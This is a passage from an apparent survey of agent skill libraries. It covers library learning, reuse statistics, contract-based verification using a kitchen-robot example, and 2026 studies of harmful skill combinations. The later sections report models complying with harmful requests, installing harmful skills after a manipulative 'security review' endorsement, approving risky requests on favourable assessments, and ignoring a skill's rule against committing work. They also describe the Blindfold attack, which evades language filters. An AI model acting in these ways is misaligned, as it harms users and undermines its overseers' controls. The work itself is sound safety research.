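LRLL takes its alternation of wake and sleep from DreamCoder, a system that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DreamCoder*, before language models wrote most generated code. DreamCoder learned to edit text and draw pictures by building "a library of increasingly complex composable functions", as Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si put it in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a later critique of library learning. It had an explicit rule for deciding which functions deserve a place. The best library L is the one that minimises

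|L| + Σᵢ |pᵢ|,

where |L| is the length of the library and |pᵢ| is the length of program i when written with the library's functions. The |L| term discourages the system from storing everything, and the sum rewards functions that shorten many programs. DreamCoder measures length by way of probabilities, so a call to a frequently used function counts as shorter than a call to a rare one.

Storing `put_in_box` as a function saves lines from its second use. Its body takes 8 lines, and the stored function takes 10 with its first line and description. If only one program needs these steps, writing them out takes 8 lines, while storing the function and calling it takes 11. With two programs, the totals are 16 and 12, and with twenty, the stored function saves 130 lines.

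Searching for the best library takes a lot of computation, since any fragment of any program might become a function. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) presented Stitch, which builds candidate functions from the top down and discards whole groups of them early when they cannot shorten the programs enough. Stitch ran between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and compressed programs about as well or better.

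Shortening a library can make it harder to read. Suppose many of the kitchen robot's programs close the gripper on something, lift it 20 centimetres and then locate the next place to go. Turning those steps into a function would save many lines, but the function would begin in the middle of one action and end before the next, and no short name would describe it. Anyone reading a program that calls it would have to look up the definition to learn that the robot is now holding something. With a few layers of such functions, a reader may have to keep half a dozen definitions in mind to follow a very short program.

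The problem is worse when software chooses the functions, because Stitch gives them numbered labels. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is a system that addresses this by having a language model name and describe each function Stitch finds, after seeing examples of its use. The names made the code easier for people to read. LILO also solved more tasks with them, because they gave the model that writes new programs information about what each function was for. But a good name can't fix code that is badly divided into functions. And because the model infers the name from examples, a function that has only been used on mugs could get a name that is too narrow or too broad for what it does.

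LRLL has no such measure of length. It relies on prompting the model to write general functions, which probably gives more natural names and boundaries than pure compression would. But the model can add a function that only one program will ever use, and no step in the algorithm would reject it for that reason.

### Editing functions already in use

Other systems let the agent change its existing functions. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) argues that earlier libraries were flat collections or fixed graphs with no principled way to improve them. It proposes a network of programs that the agent repairs and reorganises as new tasks arise.

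*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an editable library called SpeedRunner in three text-based simulated worlds. An acting agent attempts ten tasks with the current functions. A coding agent then writes programs to analyse the records of those attempts, and it may add, edit or delete any function. In one case, the function `travel_to_resource` kept returning "not found". The coding agent checked how often the acting agent had called it and wrote a helper that searches the immediate neighbourhood. It marks such helpers as private, so other functions can call them but the acting agent does not see them in its list. This shortens the prompt, but a reviewer still has to read the helpers.

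SpeedRunner labels each record with the library version that produced it, so the coding agent can look for functions that got worse after an edit. It doesn't test an edit before using it. Huang and colleagues ruled out replay because they wanted a method for settings where an agent cannot rewind the world and try again. An edit to a shared helper therefore reaches all its callers in the next ten tasks, and any regression shows up only in the results.

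In BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions, SpeedRunner raised the success rate from about 67% without any learning to nearly 100%, and cut the text the model had to generate to about an eighth. In Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, SpeedRunner did better than the other methods, but every method finished with less than 30% of the possible achievements.

Huang and colleagues also compared how the Crafter functions call one another. They measured *density*, the number of direct calls between functions divided by the number possible:

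density = |E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)),

where |V| is the number of functions and |E| is the number of ordered pairs in which one calls the other. SpeedRunner's density was 0.149 and Voyager's was 0.0005. Part of this gap comes from size. If every function calls two others, a library of 30 functions has a density of 0.07 and a library of 1,000 has a density of 0.002. But size doesn't explain all of it, because a density of 0.0005 in a library of 1,000 would mean only about 500 calls, or one for every two functions. Voyager was also at a disadvantage, since the researchers had removed its ability to retry a task from the same state, and its library eventually outgrew the model's context limit and stopped changing.

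A library with more shared helpers has less duplicated code, so there is less to read, but an edit can affect more functions. Changing one of SpeedRunner's shared helpers can alter the behaviour of many functions, while an edit in Voyager's library would usually affect only one.

### How often agents reuse what they store

Two studies of systems for mathematics suggest that agents may hardly reuse their libraries. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined the logs of LEGO-Prover, which writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks them mechanically. LEGO-Prover stores *lemmas*, small proven results meant to help with later proofs. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Six lemmas recurred by name, none in more than two solutions.

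In a further test of LEGO-Prover, each problem had its own storage, so nothing learned on one could help with another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. LEGO-Prover's effectiveness apparently did not come from sharing lemmas between problems.

TroVE, which writes Python functions for mathematics questions, gave a similar result. It makes 15 attempts at each question, five of them with functions from its library, and takes a majority vote. Over 3,201 test questions, its libraries accumulated 15 functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for prime numbers, three times in total. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped TroVE from using its library but kept the 15 attempts, accuracy on number theory questions rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. They attribute TroVE's advantage over simpler methods to the repeated attempts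 and the vote.

A lemma might also help as an example to imitate rather than copy exactly. In their 2025 follow-up, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse by measuring what share of a lemma's words would have to be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear, in order, inside a proof. Material from the lemmas in the prompts did appear in proofs, and with GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a lemma word for word. But the retrieved lemmas were no more likely than unretrieved ones to resemble parts of two different proofs, which suggests that each was too specific to help with more than one.

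The follow-up also found that one LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler method without a library. With the same amount of computing, GPT-4o-mini proved 17.5% of the test theorems with LEGO-Prover and 35.9% with the simpler method. With GPT-4o, on a fifth of the test set, both methods proved about 23%. DreamCoder's length rule would have excluded a lemma with only one use from the library.

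These findings are strong for the systems they cover, but those systems ran mostly on models that are now old. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied for a library to help. A library may be more useful when tasks repeat, as they do for a robot that picks things up all day in one kitchen. Newer models may also write better libraries. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small set of skills and used them often, while the much older GPT-4o accumulated more skills and used them less.

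Reuse rates published in 2026 are generally far higher, though they measure different things. In *SkillAny* (2026), an agent that operates websites called a retrieved skill in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the site. *SkillCraft* (2026) reports that agents called their skills an average of 2.3 to 4.9 times, on a benchmark built so that harder tasks repeat the same combinations of operations. In *LAGO* (2026), agents that handed parts of a task to smaller agents took the smaller agent's specification from a library, instead of writing a new one, in 79% to 86% of cases. The paper warns that this figure measures only retrieval, not whether the retrieved content helped.

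These figures are all consistent with the finding that most stored items go unused. Suppose a library has 100 functions, every new program calls one of the same five, and nothing calls the other 95. The reuse rate is then 100% if it measures the share of new programs that call a stored function, and 5% if it measures the share of stored functions that are called.

SEAR gives the best evidence that reuse can help a robot, because it compared agents with and without an inherited library over equal working time. The library raised success rates by an average of 12 percentage points for models that already succeeded on 30% to 80% of attempts, compared with 3 points for models below that range and about 1 point for models above it. In one scene, a program written by the model Kimi K3 failed all ten trials at putting a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl, because the gripper's fingers came down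 on top of the banana. With the library, the model called a function, from an earlier banana task, that finds the banana's long axis and pinches across it, and all ten trials succeeded.

Reuse was uneven even in that study. DeepSeek V4 Flash imported library code in only 20% of its programs for the hardest tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash called most of its skills only once. Wang and colleagues found that weak models rarely reused what they had saved. These results, along with the bowl-rim routine that 66 later programs called, suggest that a few functions account for much of the reuse in a library, while many are rarely called.

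Low reuse makes a skill library safer but less worthwhile. If no other skill calls a function, a fault in it can affect only the programs that call it directly, and the reviewer has few combinations to consider. But the agent gains little by keeping the function, and the reviewer has spent time approving code that wasn't needed. At one minute per lemma, reading LEGO-Prover's library would take more than 300 hours, and only one of its lemmas was shared by two proofs. High reuse makes the library more useful, but many later programs then depend on each heavily used function.

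It would make sense for reviewers to focus mostly on those few functions, which usage counts like those in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* can identify. But the counts accumulate only after a function has entered the library, so there were none when the reviewer first saw `put_in_box`, which was then ten lines for putting away a mug.

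## When checking each function separately is enough

The reviewer who approves `put_in_box` can't know which programs will call it later. This need not matter if the function comes with a *contract*, a precise statement of what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. Anyone who reviews a later caller can then rely on the contract without reading the function's code. Computer scientists have had rules for reasoning with contracts since 1969, and under certain conditions those rules make it enough to check each function separately.

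### What a contract lets a reviewer skip

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs. The usual notation today is

{P} C {Q},

which means that if condition P holds when program C starts, condition Q will hold when C finishes. P is the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*. If P doesn't hold at the start, or if C never finishes, the formula guarantees nothing.

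*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) offered guidelines of this kind for writing object-oriented software. Eiffel Software, which makes a programming language with built-in contracts, explains the idea with an airline passenger. The passenger must reach Santa Barbara airport at least five minutes before departure, with acceptable baggage and a paid ticket, and in return gets to Chicago. A passenger who arrives late has no claim on the airline. Similarly, a function guarantees its postcondition only if the caller has met its precondition.

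For two functions in sequence, the rule is:

if {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, then {P} A; B {R},

where A; B means running A and then B. A's postcondition need not match B's precondition word for word, as long as it implies it. A reviewer who has both contracts can apply this rule without opening either function.

The same reasoning extends to a whole library. People vouch for the contracts of the primitives. A reviewer then checks each new function against its own contract, assuming the functions it calls meet theirs. If no function calls itself, directly or through others, these checks build up from the primitives to show that every function in the library meets its contract. Reviewing a function that calls five others means reading one body and five contracts, however large the library is.

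A robot's grasp sometimes slips, so its functions will meet their contracts only most of the time. Let εᵢ be the highest probability that step i misses its postcondition, over all the states that satisfy its precondition. A sequence of n steps then fails with probability at most ε₁ + … + εₙ, even if the failures are related. For ten steps at 2% each, the bound is 20%. The εs are hard to estimate because an acceptance test covers only a few of the states that satisfy the precondition.

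### A cup and a drawer

Suppose the kitchen robot learns two new functions:

```python
def pick(item):
    """Pick up the named item."""
    x, y, z = locate(item)
    open_gripper()
    move_arm(x, y, z)
    close_gripper()
    move_arm(x, y, z + 0.20)

def open_drawer():
    """Pull the drawer open."""
    x, y, z = locate("gap behind drawer handle")
    move_arm(x, y, z + 0.10)
    move_arm(x, y, z)
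    move_arm(x - 0.25, y, z)
    move_arm(x - 0.25, y, z + 0.10)
```

`open_drawer` lowers the closed fingertips into the gap behind the handle, draws the arm back 25 centimetres and lifts the fingertips out. The agent tests `pick` on a cup, and tests `open_drawer` with the gripper closed and empty. Both pass, and a reviewer approves both. Then the agent writes a caller:

```python
def put_in_drawer(item):
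    """Put the named item in the drawer."""
    pick(item)
    open_drawer()
    x, y, z = locate("drawer")
    move_arm(x, y, z + 0.10)
    open_gripper()
```

The function's acceptance test uses a tea towel. The cloth is thin enough that the gripper can hold it and still fit its fingertips behind the drawer handle. The drawer opens, the towel drops in, and the function enters the library. Some weeks later, somebody asks the robot to put a cup in the drawer. The cup is too wide to fit behind the handle and hits it. `move_arm` reports a collision and the program stops, with the drawer shut and the cup still in the gripper.

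The agent traces the error to `open_drawer` and repairs it by adding `open_gripper()` and `close_gripper()` at the start, so that the fingertips are always free when they reach the handle. The repaired function passes its own test, and would pass even if the gripper started with a cup in it, because the judge checks only whether the drawer is open. The reviewer sees two added lines with an obvious purpose. But `put_in_drawer` now drops the cup on the table before the drawer opens. It also drops the towel, which it had put away correctly for weeks, and any other caller that carries something while opening the drawer will drop it too.

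A contract could have prevented this. Based on how the agent tested it, `open_drawer` might have the precondition "the gripper is closed and empty, and the drawer is shut and within reach" and the postcondition "the drawer is open by 25 centimetres". The postcondition of `pick`, "the item is in the gripper", doesn't imply that the gripper is empty, so the sequence rule fails at the second line of `put_in_drawer`. A reviewer can see this without running the robot.

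The natural fix is to open the drawer first and pick up the cup afterwards. To approve that order, the reviewer has to know that the cup will still be within reach once the drawer is open, and the postcondition of `open_drawer` covers only the drawer. The contract therefore also has to list what the function may change. In Norvell (2009), a set of university slides on specifying methods, this list is a *modifies* clause. One example is a method that moves a point sideways and may change its x coordinate, but not its y. The clause supports a further rule: if condition F concerns only things that C may not change, then {P} C {Q} also gives

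{P and F} C {Q and F}.

Here F would be "the cup is on the table within reach". Without this rule, the reviewer would have to re-establish every fact about the kitchen after each step.

The last requirement concerns repairs. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), dealt with a similar problem in object-oriented programs, where one kind of object can stand in for another. They argued that any property proved about the general kind should also hold for the kind that replaces it. Lecture slides from the University of Washington break this down for single methods, and the same test works for a new version of a stored function. Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and M for the set of things the function may change. The new version is a safe replacement if

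P_old implies P_new, Q_new implies Q_old, and M_new is contained in M_old.

If the new version of a function requires nothing extra from its callers, guarantees at least as much as the old one, and has no additional side effects, the reviewer doesn't need to check its callers. Otherwise, someone has to check each direct caller, but can stop at any caller whose own contract still holds, without checking the functions that call it.

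Whether the drawer repair passes this test depends on what the original contract covered. The contract might have covered only the conditions of the original test, or it might have been broad enough to include the towel.

| | Narrow contract | Generous contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper before `open_drawer` runs | Closed and empty | Closed, holding nothing thicker than a cloth |
| What `open_drawer` may change | Arm and drawer | Arm and drawer |
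| May `put_in_drawer` carry a towel? | No, because the gripper isn't empty | Yes |
| Is the repair a safe replacement? | Yes, because an empty gripper has nothing to drop | No, because it changes what the gripper holds |

Under the narrow contract, the reviewer rejects `put_in_drawer` on arrival, even though it has just put a towel away successfully. Nothing in the library then depends on holding an object while `open_drawer` runs, so the repair does no harm. Under the generous contract, the reviewer can accept `put_in_drawer` for thin items and rejects the repair. Either way, the reviewer can catch the fault by reading only the changed function and a few contracts. Without a contract, both changes look correct and the towel ends up on the table.

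This protects only the programs that somebody checks, and no reviewer sees the one-off programs that the agent also writes. To protect those, software would have to compare contracts at each call, as some robot systems that attach contracts to skills already do.

### How approved functions interfere

An *interaction* is behaviour that appears when skills run together but not when a reviewer examines each alone. The drawer example contains several kinds of interaction, and evidence of them appears in different places.

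`open_drawer` always needed narrow fingertips, but nobody had written this down. Unstated preconditions like this can stay hidden for a long time because the tests happen to satisfy them. Li and colleagues cite an example from SEAR's simulated tasks. A program developed on one set of these tasks succeeded 94.4% of the time from new starting states, but only 9% of the time after the researchers moved the camera. The program relied on the camera position but never checked it. A neural network trained for the same tasks still succeeded 69% of the time with the camera moved, so the code depended much more on the camera position.

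Even if every precondition were written down, shared physical state would still be a problem. `pick` and `open_drawer` never call each other or exchange values, so a diagram of the library's calls would show no link between them, but they affect each other because the robot has only one gripper. Global variables cause a similar problem because any part of a program can change them, though a reviewer can at least search for them by name. No line of the original `open_drawer` mentions the object in the gripper, even though whether the function works depends on it.

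The repair also changed what `put_in_drawer` does without changing its text, so the earlier approval no longer covers what it does. Something similar happened in DynaHarness, a 2026 system that revises the shared software around a robot-controlling model. One revision made a routine for putting things into a microwave apply to every fixture in the kitchen. It passed a comparison with the old version on the cases that had prompted the change. Li and colleagues report that in the next full evaluation, groups of tests that involved placing an object on a stove had 79 fewer successes. Undoing the revision restored them.

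A true description can also cause trouble. After the repair, `open_drawer` does pull the drawer open, but its description doesn't warn that a cup held in the gripper will fall. A model that reads only that description may well call the function with its gripper full. The repair also made the description of `put_in_drawer` false, even though no one changed it. Correct contracts won't prevent these problems if the model chooses functions by their one-line descriptions and no software checks the calls.

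### Why physical contracts stay incomplete

In ordinary software, the programming language limits what a function can reach, and tools can often check a modifies clause automatically. But a robot's arm can move anything it touches. A full precondition for `open_drawer` would have to exclude a chair in front of the drawer, a whisk jammed against the frame, and a toddler's fingers on the edge. Its list of effects would include the contents sliding when the drawer moves. A reviewer can add conditions and effects as they come to mind, but neither list is ever clearly complete.

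Li and colleagues point out that instructions for physical tasks usually leave out how far a drawer must open, where an object has to end up and what counts as finishing safely. An opening of 25 centimetres is enough for a towel but may be too little for a baking tray. Postconditions that cover only the task's goal can also miss safety violations. In SafeVLA-Bench, a test of neural robot controllers, between 38% and 56% of successful runs in simulated kitchens broke at least one safety rule.

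A robot must also be able to tell whether a precondition holds. If the software checks that the gripper is empty by measuring the gap between its closed fingers, a thin towel would leave almost no gap, so the check would pass and the repaired `open_drawer` would drop the towel. Li and colleagues note that even a program verified against a correct specification can act unsafely if the robot misjudges its surroundings or an action's effect differs from the one in the model.

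Reviewers also cannot simply accept contracts that a model writes. On Planetarium, a benchmark for translating plain English into a formal language for planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations followed the language's grammar, but only 24.8% meant what the English meant. Newer models should do better, but the gap shows that a contract can pass a check of its form and still be wrong.

Incomplete contracts are still useful. Li and colleagues observe that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and the boundaries of a work area, are easier to specify and enforce. They also describe a method that converts generated robot programs into state diagrams, checks these against safety rules, and proves that, under stated assumptions, programs that pass separately will also obey the rules when combined. For the kitchen robot, a one-line contract covering only what the gripper holds would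 have caught the drawer fault, but it would not help with the toddler.

### A security property that connection destroys

A system can lack a good property that all its parts have. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed this for an important security property. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example that can be checked by hand.

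The example concerns systems that handle both secret and public messages. Such a system is *deducibility secure* if someone who sees only the public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. At some point it issues a public "stop", then announces "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it has handled. Someone who hears "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A may have sent any number of secret messages. A is therefore secure by itself, and so is System B, which works the same way except that it receives "stop" from outside.

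When A and B are connected, each one's outgoing secret messages go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Let s be the number of secret messages that pass between them before "stop", a the number that reach A from outside, and b the number that reach B from outside. A announces whether s + a is odd or even, and B announces whether s + b is odd or even. Both counts include s, so the announcements agree if a + b is even and differ if it is odd. If they differ, the listener knows at least one secret message came in from outside. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that people can find ways to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

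The trouble appears in B, whose announcement changes if a secret message arrives just before "stop". A stronger property, *restrictiveness*, forbids this by requiring that a secret input leave unchanged everything that affects the system's later public behaviour. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proved that restrictive systems stay restrictive when connected, so builders of a large system can check this property one part at a time.

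These results depend on the report's model, in which secret information enters only through labelled inputs and a restrictive system must accept any input at any time. How the systems are connected also matters. In the example, messages travel in both directions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a closely related property, is preserved when there is no such feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* reaches a similar conclusion for a wider family of security properties, which are generally preserved when systems run side by side or in a chain, but generally not when there is feedback.

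McCullough's result is therefore compatible with Hoare's sequence rule. Secrecy depends on all the ways a system could have behaved, whereas a contract about a cup concerns what happens in one run. The result also doesn't show how often real systems lose a property when people connect them. Its practical use is to help someone reviewing a skill library choose which properties to check. "Leaves any held object in the gripper" is a better choice than "Opens the drawer when the gripper is empty", which doesn't cover calls made while the gripper holds a cup. If every function in a chain leaves held objects in the gripper, the whole chain does too.

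### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

A more recent argument concerns what an agent can do rather than what an observer can learn. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule lists the capabilities that must all be present and the new ones they make possible. The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Given a set F of forbidden capabilities, A is safe if cl(A) contains no member of F.

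Spera's proof that two safe sets can have an unsafe union needs only three capabilities and one rule. In the kitchen, let u₁ be carrying an object, u₂ opening the gripper on the way to the drawer, and f dropping the object. The rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

`pick` provides u₁ and the repaired `open_drawer` provides u₂. Neither function can drop a carried object by itself, because the failure requires both capabilities together. If each rule needed only one capability, joining two sets of capabilities would make nothing possible that wasn't already possible with one of them.

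Such joint requirements are common, appearing in 42.6% of the 900 recorded runs in which Spera studied agents using several tools. Most are probably harmless, such as a travel agent needing both a flight and a hotel before it can issue an itinerary. Li and colleagues describe a more hostile example from robotics, an attack called Blindfold. It builds harmful sequences out of actions that look innocent one at a time, so filters that read only the language miss them.

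The proof is correct, but it assumes that someone has already listed the forbidden outcomes and the rules that lead to them. It also assumes that capabilities are permanent once gained, which is a poor fit for a gripper. Picking up the cup before opening the drawer ends badly, while the opposite order is fine, but the model ignores order and treats both the same. It would therefore flag some libraries whose programs never combine the functions in a harmful way.

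Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, since logicians and security researchers have long known of similar effects. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) call the result an existence proof on abstract graphs that doesn't predict how often the failure occurs in real collections. They set out to measure that frequency.

Some of the paper's other claims are less reliable. Spera says that added capabilities bring diminishing gains, but in his three-part example u₁ and u₂ reach one capability each alone and three together. He also says that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is computationally hard. His own fast method for computing closures can settle this by testing the whole set once, then testing it once with each capability left out. Listing every such set in a large library would take much longer.

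Spera concludes that no architecture that validates components one at a time and then combines them has a formal guarantee of safety. This is true if validation means checking only whether each component could reach a forbidden outcome by itself. Contracts add a check wherever one function follows another, and the contract for `open_drawer` would have caught the drop at that point.

Spera shows that when a new rule arrives, software can recheck the whole set in time roughly proportional to its size. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) relates his framework to Datalog, a language for stating rules that software can apply. The computation would be easy even for a very large library. But somebody first has to write the rule that opening the gripper while carrying an object drops it, and a person who had thought of that could just as well have put it in the contract.

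### Telephone features

Telephone engineers had the same problem long before language models wrote code. Once software controlled the exchanges, companies could sell optional features such as call forwarding, call waiting and call barring. Engineers could develop and test each feature separately and still find that two of them worked incorrectly together on the same call. They called this the *feature-interaction problem*.

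Suppose Ann's line bars calls to a premium-rate number, and Ben has forwarded his line to that number. When Ann calls Ben, the barring feature checks the number she dialled, which is Ben's, and lets the call through. The forwarding feature then connects her to the number her line was supposed to block, even though both features worked as their designers intended.

In other cases the features require incompatible actions. With call waiting, a customer already on the phone hears a tone when somebody else rings. With forwarding on busy, the exchange sends the second caller to another number. If one customer has both features, a single incoming call triggers both, and the exchange can't offer the call to the customer and divert it at the same time. Someone has to decide which feature takes priority, and a more careful description of either one wouldn't settle that. The drawer repair involves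 a similar decision, because when the robot reaches the drawer with its gripper full, people may want it to put the object down gently, or to refuse and report the problem.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of features. A set of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 features and 4,950 for 100. Adding one more feature to those 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. Features that share nothing can't conflict, so keeping features well separated removes many of these cases. But telephone features often act on the same call, and most of the kitchen robot's functions use the same gripper, so a reviewer can rule out few pairs without checking them.

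## Measured failures among skills that were approved one at a time

The number of pairs in a library is only an upper limit on how many pairs conflict. To find the actual number, someone has to test the approved skills together. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with the document skills that people install for coding agents, because public registries hold thousands of them. One group used trained prompts instead. None of them tested functions that an agent had written for a robot, so their results need to be adapted before they apply to the kitchen.

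### Risky pairs in a public registry

Alongside Spera's theorem, *When Safe Skills Collide* presents a count covering 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Wang and colleagues built SkillReact, a program that searches each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and using passwords. They also listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. One is file reading plus network access, because an agent with both could send private files to a stranger.

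Write Cap(A) for the capabilities of skill A, and F for a forbidden pattern. Skill A fails individual inspection if F ⊆ Cap(A), meaning that it has every capability in the pattern. SkillReact flags a pair of skills that both passed if

F ⊆ Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B).

Suppose an expense tracker reads receipts from the disk and a calendar helper contacts a web service. Each skill passes on its own, but SkillReact flags the pair because the pattern it checks for combines disk reads with web access, and an agent with both skills installed can do both.

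Of the 1,520 skills, 651 passed individual inspection. These form 211,575 possible pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25%. The combination of file reading and network access appeared in 72% of the flagged pairs, sometimes alongside other patterns.

The capability labels are crude, so this doesn't mean that 22% of pairs are dangerous. SkillReact looks for telltale words and code, so the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that a skill uses credentials. Wang and colleagues compared its labels for 50 skills with those of a language model, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.17. Network access scored 0.50, but file reading, one of the two capabilities in the most common pattern, scored 0.03, barely better than chance.

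Wang and colleagues checked 20 flagged cases from each of the ten patterns to estimate how many flags were real. Two language models assessed each case, and then a person decided whether both capabilities were present and could plausibly lead to the harm in question. The person accepted 39 of the 200 cases. After weighting by how common each pattern is, they estimate that 18.2% of the flagged cases are real, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

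That estimate depends heavily on a few of the auditor's decisions. Cases that combine file reading with network access make up 43% of those flagged, and the auditor accepted only two of the 20 checked from this group. Accepting one more would have raised the overall figure by about two points. The auditor also saw the two models' verdicts first, and upheld all 159 on which they agreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdicts could have swayed the auditor, though the models may have been right each time. No second person checked the decisions.

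The 18.2% refers to combinations of a pair and a pattern, and one pair can match several patterns. To estimate the share of pairs, Wang and colleagues assume that a pair's matches are either all real or all false, which gives

0.2225 × 0.182 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% of all pairs. Without this assumption, the same audit implies only that the share is at most about 6.8%, and it could be below 4% if the real matches cluster in a few pairs. Even 4% adds up quickly. Somebody who picked ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs and, on average, nearly two risky ones.

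### A check at installation

Wang and colleagues turned the rule into a check that runs when somebody installs a skill. It combines the new skill's capabilities with those already installed and looks for forbidden patterns that the new skill completes. If it finds one, it blocks the installation or gives a warning, depending on how serious the pattern is. A second mode lists each installed skill that forms a pattern with the new one and shows the text or code behind each label, so that a person can judge whether the risk is real. Both modes finish in under a millisecond on the full collection.

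The first mode warns only about patterns that are new to the collection, so once a user has accepted a combination of file reading and network access, later skills that create the same combination raise no warning. Because 57% of the registry's skills match a pattern by themselves, an ordinary collection would probably reach this point soon. The second mode still lists later pairs, but it would miss a pattern spread over three skills. Neither mode can detect a danger outside the ten patterns or correct a wrong label.

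As it stands, the check would do little for the kitchen robot, because `put_in_box` already uses all four of the robot's primitives and no later function can add anything to the union. A useful version would need finer labels, like the carrying and gripper-opening capabilities in the kitchen version of Spera's proof.

### What a model does with a combination

A risky pair of skills makes a harmful action possible, but it causes harm only if the model takes that action. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the same harmful request and changing only the skills in the prompt. They ran six models from companies other than Anthropic three times each under every condition. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a pair that SkillReact had flagged, so the flagged pair did not make them comply more often.

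Models differed a great deal in this respect. In a separate test of three tool-using Claude models, Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole of a harmful request in all nine trials, Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Opus 4.7 attempted only the first part in eight and refused in one.

These requests were openly harmful, however, and the six models in the control experiment only wrote answers, without tools to act on them. A skill library's owner has more reason to worry about an ordinary request that goes wrong because of how two skills combine. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* using SCR-Bench, a three-part benchmark of simulated environments. A trial counts as harmful only if the agent changes something, such as a setting or an approval.

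In the first part, one skill can only look things up and another can act on them. Across nine models, an ordinary request led to a harmful action in 33.6% of trials when the agent had both skills, 1.4% when it had only the acting skill, and none when it had only the lookup skill. Much of this contrast comes from the scoring, which counts a trial as harmful only if the agent acts on the target that the lookup skill found, and that is nearly impossible with one skill missing. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills, the rate ranged from zero to 91.5%.

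In the second part, a skill that presented itself as a security review gave an endorsement before the agent decided whether to install a harmful skill. Five models each made 401 of these decisions. On average, they installed the harmful skill 1.1% of the time without the endorsement and 83.9% of the time with it. The reviewing skill did nothing harmful itself, but the models treated its output as authority for installations they would otherwise have refused.

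The third part tests whether background information makes a model more willing to approve a risky request. The approval rate rose from 15.7% with unrelated information to 34.0% when another skill had supplied a favourable assessment that did not authorise the request. The table gives the results for the five models tested on all three parts.

| Model | Harmful action with both skills | Harmful installation after endorsement | Risky approvals, unrelated information | Risky approvals, favourable assessment |
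|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 47.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted one kind of skill combination completely but failed on another every time. Testing a model on one kind of interaction therefore doesn't show that it is safe on the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

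Xie and colleagues also report a 71.8% relative increase in risky approvals, from 15.7% to 27.0%, when the model received a related task description but no output from another skill. The increase is evidence that context affects approvals, but not that skills interfere with each other.

A smaller comparison, covering 52 of the decisions, is more useful for deciding how to write skills. The models approved 14.6% of risky requests when given unrelated information, 18.4% when another skill reported plain findings, and 39.6% when that skill gave a favourable assessment. So it may be safer for a skill to report what it found than to judge whether something is acceptable. For the kitchen robot, a function could return "the box contains a wine glass" and leave the decision to its caller. If it were instead called `safe_to_drop` and returned `True`, any caller might stop checking. The agent in SEAR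 made a similar mistake when it saved its own check's verdict as a fact.

### Similar skills that displace one another

Two skills can also interfere without either doing anything dangerous. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed which skills the coding agent Claude Code would load in thousands of public software projects. It estimates that nearly one in four installed skills does the same job as another skill in its project. The model chooses between the two by reading their names and descriptions.

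They then ran 312 such pairs on three Claude models. Adding the similar skill cut use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill cut it by 5.9. The agents completed as many tasks as before. In one case, the original skill forbade the agent to commit its work to the project's history. The similar skill had no such rule, so the agent committed the work and still completed the task.

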